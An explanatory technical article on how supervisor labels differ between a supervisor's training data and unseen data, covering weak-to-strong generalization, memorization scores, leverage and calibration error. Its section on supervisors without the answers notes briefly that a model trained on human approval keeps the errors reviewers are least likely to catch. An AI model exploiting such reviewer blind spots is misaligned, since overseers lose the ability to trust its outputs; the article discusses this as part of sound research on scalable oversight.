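# Supervisor labels on data the supervisor was trained on versus unseen data

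## What changes when a supervisor labels examples it has already been trained on?

A machine learning model trained on labelled examples can then label examples for another model to learn from. The first model is called the *supervisor* and the second the *student*. Companies use this method to compress a large model into one that is cheaper to run, and to extend a small set of human labels to a much larger set of unlabelled data. Safety researchers use it to prepare, on a small scale, for a time when people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

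A supervisor may label some examples from its own training data, where it has already seen the answers, and others that are new to it. Its labels on the two groups can differ in accuracy, confidence and the mistakes they contain, and these differences can affect how well a student trained on the labels performs.

### Three steps and a score

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model as the supervisor and a large model as the student.

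1. Train the supervisor on a dataset in which every example has a *recorded label*. This is simply the label stored in the dataset. Somebody or something put it there, and it may be wrong.
2. Let the supervisor label a set of examples, the *transfer set*. It can give *hard labels*, a single class for each example ("cat"), or *soft labels*, a probability for every class ("cat 0.8, dog 0.2"). Soft labels have good *calibration* if about 80% of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 are right.
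3. Train the student on the transfer set, with the supervisor's labels as its targets.

The same three steps have other names elsewhere. In *distillation*, where the student is usually the smaller model, the supervisor is called the "teacher". In work with unlabelled data, a model's prediction is called a *pseudo-label* when it is used for training, and *self-training* means repeatedly training a model on its own pseudo-labels or its predecessor's.

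Burns and colleagues also trained a second copy of the large model on the true labels. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, the best one could expect from the student if the supervisor never erred. Their measure of success, *performance gap recovered* or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

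In one experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that correctly named the object in 56.6% of the test photographs. A student built on a much better vision model scored 64.2% on the same test set when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 0.42.

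A PGR of 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's performance. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means that it did worse. The research group EleutherAI points out that, oddly, a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, copying even its mistakes, would score 0. The test set contains none of the examples the student trained on, so such a student would have learned the supervisor's general habits, including the bad ones, rather than overfitting to single examples.

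Researchers now optimise PGR directly, so it matters what sort of labels went into the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences, while a team of AI agents reached 0.97 in five days.

### Where the transfer set comes from

A supervisor's label is *in-sample* if the example comes from the supervisor's own labelled training data, and *out-of-sample* otherwise. Which kind the student gets depends on where the transfer set comes from, and there are three possibilities.

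**The supervisor labels its own training data.** Using one labelled dataset for both models saves data. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) treats this as the standard form of distillation but identifies a weakness. The student has access only to the probabilities the supervisor assigns to its own training examples, and if the supervisor has overfitted, these may differ from the ones it would assign to unseen data. The paper's remedy is *cross-fitting*, which splits the data into folds and labels each fold with a model trained only on the others.

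**The transfer set is new data of the same kind.** Burns and colleagues used this setup in most of their work. For their language tasks, they split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test. In the language datasets, they always kept examples that shared a question or premise in the same half. Otherwise the supervisor could have labeled near copies of its training examples, and those labels would not have been truly out-of-sample. EleutherAI and Wen and colleagues also kept separate training data for supervisor and student.

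**The transfer set is data of a different or harder kind.** *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who knows the images from one type of machine and misreads scans from another. The paper distinguishes source data (on which the supervisor trains), tuning data (the transfer set) and target data (the test). It measures the shift by how much the supervisor's expected loss rises from source to tuning data. In one experiment, the supervisor trained on ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

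A change in difficulty can cause similar harm even when the subject stays the same. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. The models did no better on the hard puzzles than before that training, and sometimes did slightly worse. A supervisor trained this way would presumably be little help to a student on hard puzzles, however well it did on the easy ones.

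Whether an experiment belongs in this third group depends on how much the transfer set differs from the supervisor's training data. Wen and colleagues test their students partly on data unlike the training data, but the supervisor labels examples from the same sources it learned from, so the harder test set does not put their experiment in this group.

### The nearest-neighbour supervisor

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier is the simplest supervisor that shows the effect. It stores its training examples and gives any input the recorded label of the most similar one.

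Data 8's *Training and Testing*, a chapter of an introductory data science course, uses two blood measurements to detect chronic kidney disease. Its classifier gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar patient in the training set. Sick and healthy patients partly overlap on these measurements, so the classifier will get some new patients wrong. It gets every training patient right, because the most similar stored patient is that same patient, unless two patients have identical measurements but different diagnoses. The course therefore warns against testing a classifier on its training set.

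If this classifier labels its own training patients and a student learns from the result, the student receives the same recorded labels it would have received had nobody trained a supervisor. Replacing the blood measurements with random numbers would make the classifier useless on new patients but would not change its labels on the old ones. The student's labels therefore contain none of the errors the supervisor would make on new patients. If the recorded labels are true, the student trains on exactly what the strong ceiling trains on, and any PGR near 1 is an artefact.

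If some recorded labels are wrong, the classifier returns those too. Mitra (2021) notes in *Fitting Elephants* that when two classes do not overlap and 5% of the examples are mislabelled, the classifier's error on new examples stays below 10% with enough data.

Suppose a transfer set of 10,000 examples has 500 wrong recorded labels, scattered at random. If the supervisor was trained on these examples, it reproduces exactly those 500 errors. If the examples are new, the supervisor gives each one the recorded label of a neighbouring training example. With enough data, that neighbour belongs to the right class, but its recorded label is wrong 5% of the time. The supervisor therefore again makes about 500 mistakes, but only about 25 of them fall on examples whose own recorded labels are wrong.

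| | Supervisor's own training examples | New examples of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are actually wrong | 500 | about 500 |
| Labels that differ from the recorded label | 0 | about 950 |
| Recording errors that the supervisor repeats | 500 of 500 | about 25 of 500 |

The supervisor appears perfect on old examples and 9.5% wrong on new ones when its labels are compared with the recorded labels, but it is equally accurate on both when they are compared with the true labels. This is the limiting case of unlimited training data. With a realistic amount, the supervisor also mislabels some new examples near the border between the classes because of what it has not learned, and these mistakes are missing from its labels on the training examples.

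*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) observes that many modern models train to zero or near-zero error and still predict well, even when much of their training data is mislabelled. Such models return the recorded label on nearly every training example, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. They can also resemble that rule in repeating label errors on new examples. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) describes a network trained to fit every label in an image dataset where 30% of the dogs are mislabelled as cats. The network then labels roughly 30% of new dogs as cats, and the other classes are unaffected. Errors in the recorded labels therefore reach the student whether the supervisor labels its own training examples or new ones, though different dogs are mislabelled in each case. A network that stops training earlier will fall somewhere between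 this one and a supervisor that treats old and new examples alike.

### Four differences

Four properties of a label can change with the source of the transfer set.

**A model is usually wrong more often on new examples than on its training examples.** The difference between the two error rates is its *generalization gap*. Part of the gap comes from *memorization*, which means getting an example right only because that example was in the training data. As the kidney patients show, memorization can make in-sample labels excellent even if the supervisor has no skill.

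Two supervisors with the same error rate can affect a student's accuracy very differently. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that learn by linear methods. In a small example, they describe two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. If it can't, it filters that part out. Burns and colleagues found something similar in initial experiments with language models, where mistakes that were harder to imitate did the student less harm. Random recording errors are hard to imitate because no rule predicts them, while a blind spot that covers a whole type of question is much easier to learn. Using in-sample instead of out-of-sample labels may therefore change the kind of error as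 well as the amount.

Training on an example can also change how confident the supervisor is in its label. One-nearest-neighbour gives only hard labels, but a version that uses the five nearest stored examples can report the share with each label as a soft label. When it labels a training example, that example is one of the five. If the other four split evenly, the example's own label breaks the tie, and the supervisor reports 60% for the recorded class instead of the 50% given by the other four. The ten-point increase doesn't reflect how hard the example is.

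When a supervisor labels an example it was trained on, its label can depend on that example's own recorded label. It does if changing the recorded label and retraining the supervisor changes the label it gives. With one-nearest-neighbour, the in-sample label moves all the way; with five neighbours voting, it moves by a fifth. An out-of-sample label cannot move, since the recorded label was not used to train the supervisor.

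Mitra illustrates this last property by fitting 50 noisy points scattered around a straight line with a weighted nearest-neighbour method that must pass through every point. The fitted curve stays close to the true line almost everywhere, but has a narrow spike at each data point, where it jumps to meet the noisy value. At a new location, this supervisor's prediction therefore falls roughly on the line. A student trained on its labels for the training points gets only the noisy values at the tips of the spikes, without the good estimates in between that the supervisor has actually learned.

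### Supervisors without the answers

If the only goal is an accurate student, it may be fine for the supervisor to label examples it was trained on, and even better if the recorded labels are good. This becomes a problem when the supervisor is meant to represent something else.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that in weak-to-strong experiments, the weak model stands in for humans and the strong model for the much more capable systems they might one day oversee. Those humans won't have been given the answers. A supervisor that labels its own training data has already seen the answers, so its labels may be right, but they don't show how well it would label unseen data. The experiment therefore no longer tests how a student performs when its supervisor doesn't know the answers.

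Adding random errors to the labels until the accuracy looks human would not fix this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of test results implies about whether a model is safe to deploy. People tend to make the same errors on such tasks, and a model trained on their approval is left with the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Of the four differences, the one that probably matters most here is which examples are labelled wrongly. In-sample labels get this wrong by construction, because their mistakes come from the recorded training labels rather than the supervisor's own judgement.

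Labels on new data of the same kind are a better stand-in for future human supervision than labels on training data, but they are still optimistic. Burns and colleagues caution that the mistakes small models make today may not resemble the mistakes people will make when supervising far more capable systems. Those people may also face work that is both harder than anything they learned on and of a different kind.

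## Why is a model more accurate on its own training examples?

Training pulls a model's prediction on each training example toward that example's recorded label. For numerical labels scored by squared error, the resulting accuracy advantage has an exact formula.

### How far a prediction follows its own label

Suppose each label $y_i$ is a true value $f(x_i)$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A model trains on $n$ such examples and predicts $\hat{y}_i$ for example $i$. Measuring the same examples again gives new labels $\tilde{y}_i$, with the same true values but fresh noise. The model's unchanged predictions fit these new labels less well than the labels it was trained on.

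To see by how much, expand both squared errors and subtract. The $\hat{y}_i^2$ terms cancel. The squared labels also cancel on average, because old and new labels have the same distribution. This leaves

$$E(\tilde{y}_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 - E(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 = 2E(y_i\hat{y}_i) - 2E(\tilde{y}_i\hat{y}_i) = 2\,\text{Cov}(y_i,\hat{y}_i),$$

where the last step works because the new label is independent of the prediction. Averaging over the training set gives the model's *optimism*:

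$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Cov}(y_i,\hat{y}_i)$$

*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts that the statistician Bradley Efron used this term in 1986 for the amount by which training error understates prediction error. The covariance between an example's label and the model's prediction is large when the prediction rises and falls with the noise in that label.

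A nearest-neighbour model averages the labels of the $k$ closest stored examples. On a training example, the example's own label has a weight of $1/k$, so the optimism is $2\sigma^2/k$, or $0.4\sigma^2$ with five neighbours. With one neighbour, the optimism is $2\sigma^2$, because the model has no error against the old labels and an error of $2\sigma^2$ against the new ones, with the old and new measurements each contributing $\sigma^2$ of noise.

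The derivation does not depend on how the model works, and *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) notes that the identity holds for any fitting procedure. Efron generalised it beyond squared error. In the version given in *Assessing prediction error of nonparametric regression and classification under Bregman divergence*, the covariance is between the label and a transformed prediction.

### Leverage

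The covariance is easy to work out for least squares regression, which fits a linear formula with $p$ coefficients by minimising the squared error on the training data. The prediction on each training example is a weighted sum of all the recorded labels, and the weight on the example's own label is its *leverage*, $h_{ii}$. Raising that label by 1 and refitting the model raises the prediction on that example by $h_{ii}$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for examples with unusual inputs. The leverages of the training examples add up to $p$, so the optimism is $2\sigma^2p/n$.

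Leverage also gives the prediction the model would have made without the example. Call this prediction $\hat{y}_{(-i)}$, and suppose for a moment that the example's label happened to equal it. Adding the example to the training data would then change nothing, because the model would already fit it perfectly. The actual label differs from this imaginary one by $y_i-\hat{y}_{(-i)}$, and the prediction moves by $h_{ii}$ times that difference:

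$$\hat{y}_i = (1-h_{ii})\,\hat{y}_{(-i)} + h_{ii}\,y_i$$

The in-sample label is therefore a weighted average of the out-of-sample label and the recorded label. For example, if the recorded label is 10 and the model would have predicted 6 without it, a leverage of 0.5 gives an in-sample label of 8.

Rearranging the equation gives the *leave-one-out residual*, the error that the model would have made on the example after training only on the others. With $e_i = y_i-\hat{y}_i$ for the ordinary residual,

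$$y_i-\hat{y}_{(-i)} = \frac{e_i}{1-h_{ii}}.$$

In the example, the ordinary residual of 2 becomes a leave-one-out residual of 4. So a least squares supervisor can produce an out-of-sample label for each of its training examples without retraining. Neural networks have no exact shortcut like this.

### Closer to the label, farther from the truth

Predictions can have a low error against the recorded labels without being close to the truth. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives formulas that can be used to compare these two errors for least squares. The table shows the results for 100 training examples with a noise variance of 1, assuming that the true function is linear and the inputs are Gaussian.

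| Coefficients ($p$) | Error against the recorded labels, $1-p/n$ | Error against the truth at the training inputs, $p/n$ | Error against the truth at new inputs, $p/(n-p-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10.00 |

The true function's predictions would have a mean squared error of 1 against the recorded labels, because that is the variance of the noise. The model with 50 coefficients has an error of 0.5, which is lower only because the model has fitted part of the noise. Its mean squared error against the true function at the same inputs is also 0.5. (The two figures are equal because $p$ is half of $n$.) With more coefficients, the predictions get closer to the recorded labels and farther from the true function.

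If the labels of new examples are equally noisy, the model's error against them is 2.02, so moving to new examples seems to add 1.52 to the error. Optimism accounts for 1.00 of this increase, and would appear even on the same inputs if the model were scored against freshly measured labels. Only the remaining 0.52 is a real loss of accuracy, and it matches the rise in error against the truth from 0.50 to 1.02. Scoring a supervisor against recorded labels therefore makes its in-sample labels look about four times as accurate as its out-of-sample labels, when they are about twice as accurate.

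The real loss in accuracy on new examples arises because the training data include almost no examples of some combinations of inputs, and the fitted formula can be badly wrong there. A new example may lie far out in such a region, while a training example can't lie as far out because its own label would have constrained the formula nearby. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, on average, least squares is never more accurate at new inputs than at its training inputs. In their simulations with inputs that often take extreme values, the extra error was well above what the Gaussian formula predicts.

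Other methods can do better at new inputs than at training inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani show this for ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the coefficients toward zero, when the shrinkage is strong. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, discusses models that reproduce every recorded label exactly. These models all have the same squared error against the truth at the training inputs, $\sigma^2$, because their predictions contain all of the noise, but their errors at new inputs can differ a great deal.

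One-nearest-neighbour makes mistakes at new inputs even if the labels contain no noise, because the closest stored example is never in exactly the same place. Random forests, which average many decision trees, can reproduce the recorded label at each training input and average over several neighbours everywhere else. Like Mitra's spiky curve, such a model can be closer to the truth on unseen examples than on its training examples. Whether a supervisor's labels are more accurate on its training data than on unseen data therefore depends on the noise in the recorded labels and on how the model behaves between its training examples.

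### Leaving one example out of a classifier

For classifiers, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines a *memorization score* for each training example. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S$ the training set, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$. The score is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

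The probabilities refer to the randomness in training, such as a network's random starting weights. If a network gives an image its recorded label in 98% of training runs that include the image and 30% of runs that leave it out, the score is 0.68. This is the difference between in-sample and out-of-sample accuracy for a single example. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded label, so a mislabelled example can also have a high score.

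The probability with the example included, averaged over the training set, is the training accuracy. An example that is left out is new to a model trained on the other $n-1$, so the average probability with the example left out is the accuracy on new data. Feldman therefore notes that the average score equals the generalization gap in expectation.

If the kidney classifier from the previous section is given random numbers instead of blood measurements, and half of the patients are sick, about half of the patients will have the same diagnosis as their nearest neighbour among the others. Those patients score 0, because the classifier would have got them right anyway, and the rest score 1. The average is 0.5, which is the gap between 100% accuracy on old patients and 50% on new ones.

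### Networks trained on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how large the gap can get for neural networks. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, then trained standard image classifiers on the result without changing the training settings. Random labels give a model nothing to learn that could help it classify a new image.

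One of the networks, a small version of the Inception design, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but only 9.78% test accuracy, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. Training accuracy therefore didn't show whether the network had learned anything about the photographs. By Feldman's result, the average memorization score would be about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones.

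The method also worked on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% of the test images right. For the networks in the study, these results ruled out a common explanation at the time for the success of neural networks, which was that their design or training kept them from fitting arbitrary data.

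In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from different starting weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but their predictions for any given new image were spread evenly over the ten classes. When trained on true labels, the networks mostly agreed on both training and new images.

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random labels would give the same answer for a new image every time, so these networks were not simply copying the label of the most similar training image according to a shared measure of similarity. Two supervisors can also agree on every label in their shared training set without having learned anything in common, so their agreement on those examples is poor evidence that either is reliable.

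### How much do networks memorize when the labels are real?

Computing the memorization score directly would mean retraining a network many times for each example, or millions of times for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced the computation by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example was in the training set of about 70% of the networks, so they could compare those networks with the other 30% for all examples at once. They chose 70% as a compromise, since larger subsets are closer to the full dataset but leave fewer networks trained without a given example.

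The experiments used 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 examples scored above 0.25, and results were similar for several network designs. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, where the images vary less and each class has many more examples.

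These figures may underestimate memorization. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicate photographs. If one copy is left out of training but the other stays in, the network would still get the missing image right because it trained on the other copy and its label. The network would be right with or without the image, so the image's memorization score would be low.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut, but it missed most of the memorization. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its final layer, and then retrained only that layer on random subsets. The number of examples with a score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The frozen layers had already been trained on every label, and they placed memorized images close to other images with the same recorded label. Even a final layer that wasn't trained on an image could therefore predict its recorded label. The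 same would happen with a supervisor that had a newly trained final layer on top of a network already trained on the labels. Its labels on the supposedly held-out examples would look out-of-sample but would largely be in-sample.

### What widens or narrows the gap

**Passes over the data.** Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they fit labels that no pattern predicts, so longer training usually leads to more memorization. Attri and Guth measured how many passes over the data a network needed to get 95% of its CIFAR-10 training labels right. With all 50,000 images, their fitted formula gives about 12 passes for true labels and 36 for random ones. With a sixteenth of the images, it gives about 34 and 59. A supervisor whose training stops early may therefore have learned most of the predictable labels and relatively few of the unpredictable ones.

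Repeating data also has a cost on new data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of language models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. They compared each model's error on held-out text with the error they would have expected if all the repeated text had been new. The simplest version of their formula for the difference is

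$$\text{overfitting penalty} = P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U},$$

where $R$ is the number of passes after the first, $N$ the number of parameters, $U$ the amount of unique text, and $P$ a constant that depends on the training setup. A more detailed version fits better and has the penalty growing faster than in proportion to $R$, so each additional pass does more damage than the one before. The penalty isn't the generalization gap itself, because it leaves out the falling error on the training text. It covers only the part of the gap that comes from doing worse on new text.

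**Model size and the amount of data.** In the formula, the penalty depends on the number of parameters per unit of unique text, much as the least squares results depend on $p/n$. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports the same pattern for a different type of language model. In runs of up to 1,000 passes, larger models began to overfit earlier, and more unique data delayed overfitting.

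With more training data, a model's predictions can be almost as close to the truth at new inputs as at its training inputs. If the least squares model with 50 coefficients has 1,000 training examples instead of 100, its error against the truth is 0.050 at the training inputs and 0.053 at new ones.

But a larger model doesn't always have a wider gap. Curth fitted linear regressions with more and more inputs to 100 training examples. Once there were as many coefficients as examples, the training error stayed at zero. The error on new examples peaked around that point and then fell, which narrowed the gap. Very large networks are often past that point, so the table of least squares results is a poor guide to them.

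**Regularization.** This is a general name for techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step, dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and data augmentation trains it on altered copies of the examples. Zhang and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained on true labels with all three techniques and with none:

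| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all three | 92.18% | 77.84% | 14.34 points |
| With none | 99.53% | 59.80% | 39.73 points |

More recent work finds that weight decay has large effects in language models. Lovelace and colleagues reduced their penalty constant $P$ by about 70% by using ten times the standard weight decay. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the difference between validation and training loss for a 1-billion-parameter model fell steadily as weight decay increased.

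However, narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy does not necessarily change the labels a model gives its training examples. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay raised the test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network from 85.75% to 89.05%, but its training accuracy stayed at 100%, so it still returned every recorded label. A student trained on the network's hard labels for those training images would therefore gain nothing from the improvement.

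Suppressing memorization can also make a supervisor worse. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) assigned a random extra label to each training image and added a small output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. The extra layer had no effect on the rest of the network, which trained on the true labels as usual. On ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, so the features must have contained enough detail to tell most individual images apart. This share was higher when the network trained on a smaller part of the dataset, and dropout and weight decay reduced it in tests on CIFAR-100.

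Becker and colleagues then penalized the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by up to 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell and training accuracy did not change, so the gap between them widened even though the network memorized less by this measure. They attribute this to CIFAR-100 having too few examples of each kind of image. A network that can't memorize individual images has to rely on whatever the few examples have in common, which may be a coincidence.

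**Atypical examples.** The gap varies widely between examples. In Feldman and Zhang's study, the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images with scores near 0 are typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 are unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) also reports high scores for a digit made rare on purpose, using 100 models, each trained on a random 80% of the data.

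Feldman has a theory of why good classifiers memorize such examples. Many classes contain a few common types and many rare ones, such as birds of an unusual species or photographs from an odd angle. If the training set contains only one example of a type, the model can't work out its label from the others. Memorizing the label helps if more examples of that type turn up later and is useless if the example was a fluke, but one example isn't enough to tell which is true. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 50,000 examples and a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A model that didn't memorize them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

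Feldman and Zhang found evidence for this in CIFAR-100. They identified 1,015 pairs of a memorized training image and a test image in which training on the first made a network much more likely to classify the second correctly. The pairs included 888 different test images, most of which depended on just one training image, usually a very similar one. When they removed the training images in these pairs and retrained, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. Some of what a supervisor memorizes therefore helps it label new examples that resemble the rare ones it has seen. Memorization doesn't help it with rare types missing from its training data, and its in-sample labels don't show this weakness because it has memorized the rare examples it did see.

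## How does the supervisor's confidence differ on old and new examples?

Soft labels include the supervisor's confidence in each answer. This confidence is usually very high on the supervisor's training examples, where its answers are almost always right. On new examples, its confidence is often nearly as high, but its answers are right less often.

### Expected calibration error

A model's confidence in an answer is the highest probability in its soft label. To check these figures, researchers sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. For each bin $B_m$, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

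$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on the number of bins and tends to be too high. Small differences in ECE therefore mean little.

As with accuracy, the result depends on whether researchers score the answers against the recorded labels, as they normally do, or against the truth. If a supervisor returns every recorded label with 100% confidence and 5% of those labels are wrong, its ECE on the training data is 0 when scored against the recorded labels and 5 percentage points when scored against the truth.

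### Why confidence climbs toward 100%

Most classifiers learn by minimising *cross-entropy*. For a single example, this loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A correct answer given with 60% confidence still has a loss of 0.51, and the loss reaches zero only at 100%.

The supervisor computes a score $z_k$ for each class, and the *softmax* function converts these scores into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Once the recorded label has the highest score on every training example, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on each example. Further training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, even though no answer changes.

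Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, relate confidence to the *margin* $m$, which is the recorded label's score minus the highest other score. With $K$ classes and a positive margin,

$$\tfrac{1}{K}e^{-m} \le 1-p_y \le (K-1)e^{-m}.$$

With ten classes, a margin of 5 guarantees at least 93.9% confidence, and a margin of 10 guarantees more than 99.9%. If the model gets every training example right, its ECE on them is the average gap between its confidence and 100%, which goes to zero as the margins grow.

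The same weights also produce the scores for new examples, and some of the resulting answers are wrong. In a task with two classes, doubling the scores raises the confidence of a wrong answer from 80% to 94%. If confidence is close to 100% everywhere, the difference between confidence and accuracy is close to the error rate, so the expected calibration error (ECE) on new examples approaches the test error.

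Other losses can make a supervisor far too unconfident on its training examples, even though it gets them right. Morosini and colleagues also trained networks by squared error, with a target score of 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, a network that fits these targets perfectly has a softmax confidence of only $e/(e+9)$, or about 23%, in the recorded class.

### The calibration generalization gap

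Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the calibration error on new data into two parts:

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|$$

The second part is the *calibration generalization gap*. To measure it, researchers trained six types of neural network to tell cars from trucks in small synthetic images. Because a generative model had produced millions of these images, they could compare networks trained 100 times on the same 10,000 images with networks trained on new images in each of the 100 passes.

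The training ECE stayed close to zero for all designs, even early on, when the networks still got many training images wrong. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) suggests a reason. It links a variant of calibration error to how much adjusting a model's outputs could lower its loss. Training tends to make such easy improvements on the training data, but it can't do this on unseen data.

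The test ECE depended on whether the network saw the same images repeatedly or new images in each pass. With repeated images, both ECEs were below 5 points early in training, when the test error was still above 20%. The test ECE then began to rise while the test error was still falling. By the end, the network's confidence on most test images was in the top bin, and its test ECE was close to its test error. A supervisor can therefore become overconfident while its accuracy on new examples is still improving. With new images, the test ECE stayed at about 5 points or less.

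Throughout training, and for every design, the calibration gap was no larger than the generalization gap:

$$|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}| \le |\text{test error} - \text{training error}|$$

A version with ten classes and 25,000 images gave similar results. Carrell and colleagues do not claim that the inequality always holds, or that networks are always calibrated on their training data. The inequality is unsurprising late in training, because a network that is nearly 100% confident on every example has an ECE close to its error rate on both sets. It is more useful earlier in training, when it suggests that a supervisor with similar accuracy on old and new examples will also be similarly calibrated on both.

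Morosini and colleagues studied how calibration changes during training and how it relates to *sharpness*, a measure of how steeply the loss curves when the weights change. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with five optimizers, or rules for updating the weights. On the training data, ECE and sharpness tended to rise and fall together under all five. Under Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of the updates in different directions, the training ECE fell to near zero while the test ECE stayed high.

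They also trained a larger network with four of the optimizers, first with ordinary cross-entropy and then with a modified loss that rewards margins which persist under small changes to the image.

| Optimizer | Training ECE, ordinary loss | Test ECE, ordinary loss | Training ECE, modified loss | Test ECE, modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| AdamW | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
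| Muon | 0.3 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| SAM | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

(The ECEs are in percentage points. The test results come from the training step that did best on validation data.)

For all four optimizers, the modified loss made calibration slightly worse on the training data and better on the test data. Choosing the loss with the lower training ECE would therefore have led to worse calibration on the test data.

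Morosini and colleagues attribute the high test ECE under ordinary cross-entropy to fragile margins, which are large on the training images but collapse when those images change slightly. This resembles Mitra's fitted curve, which jumps to pass through each data point. A supervisor's confidence in its training examples may therefore be a poor guide to examples that are only slightly different.

### A confidence cut-off chosen on old examples

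Suppose a supervisor has an average confidence of 99% on its training examples and gets 99% of them right. On new examples, its average confidence is 96%, but only 85% of its answers are right. These figures and the details below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, its confidence is always either 90% or, after rounding, 100%.

| Confidence | Old examples | Right | New examples | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
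| 100% | 900 | 900 (100%) | 600 | 558 (93%) |
| 90% | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 292 (73%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 990 (99%) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

The ECE is 0 on the old examples. On the new ones it is $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 17 = 11$ points.

Now suppose the developers want to train a student only on labels the supervisor is sure of, a common step in self-training. They will accept 1% wrong labels, and they use the old examples to choose a confidence cut-off. The full set of 1,000 old labels meets that target, so they set the cut-off at 90%, which keeps all of them. On new examples, the same cut-off lets through 150 wrong labels out of 1,000.

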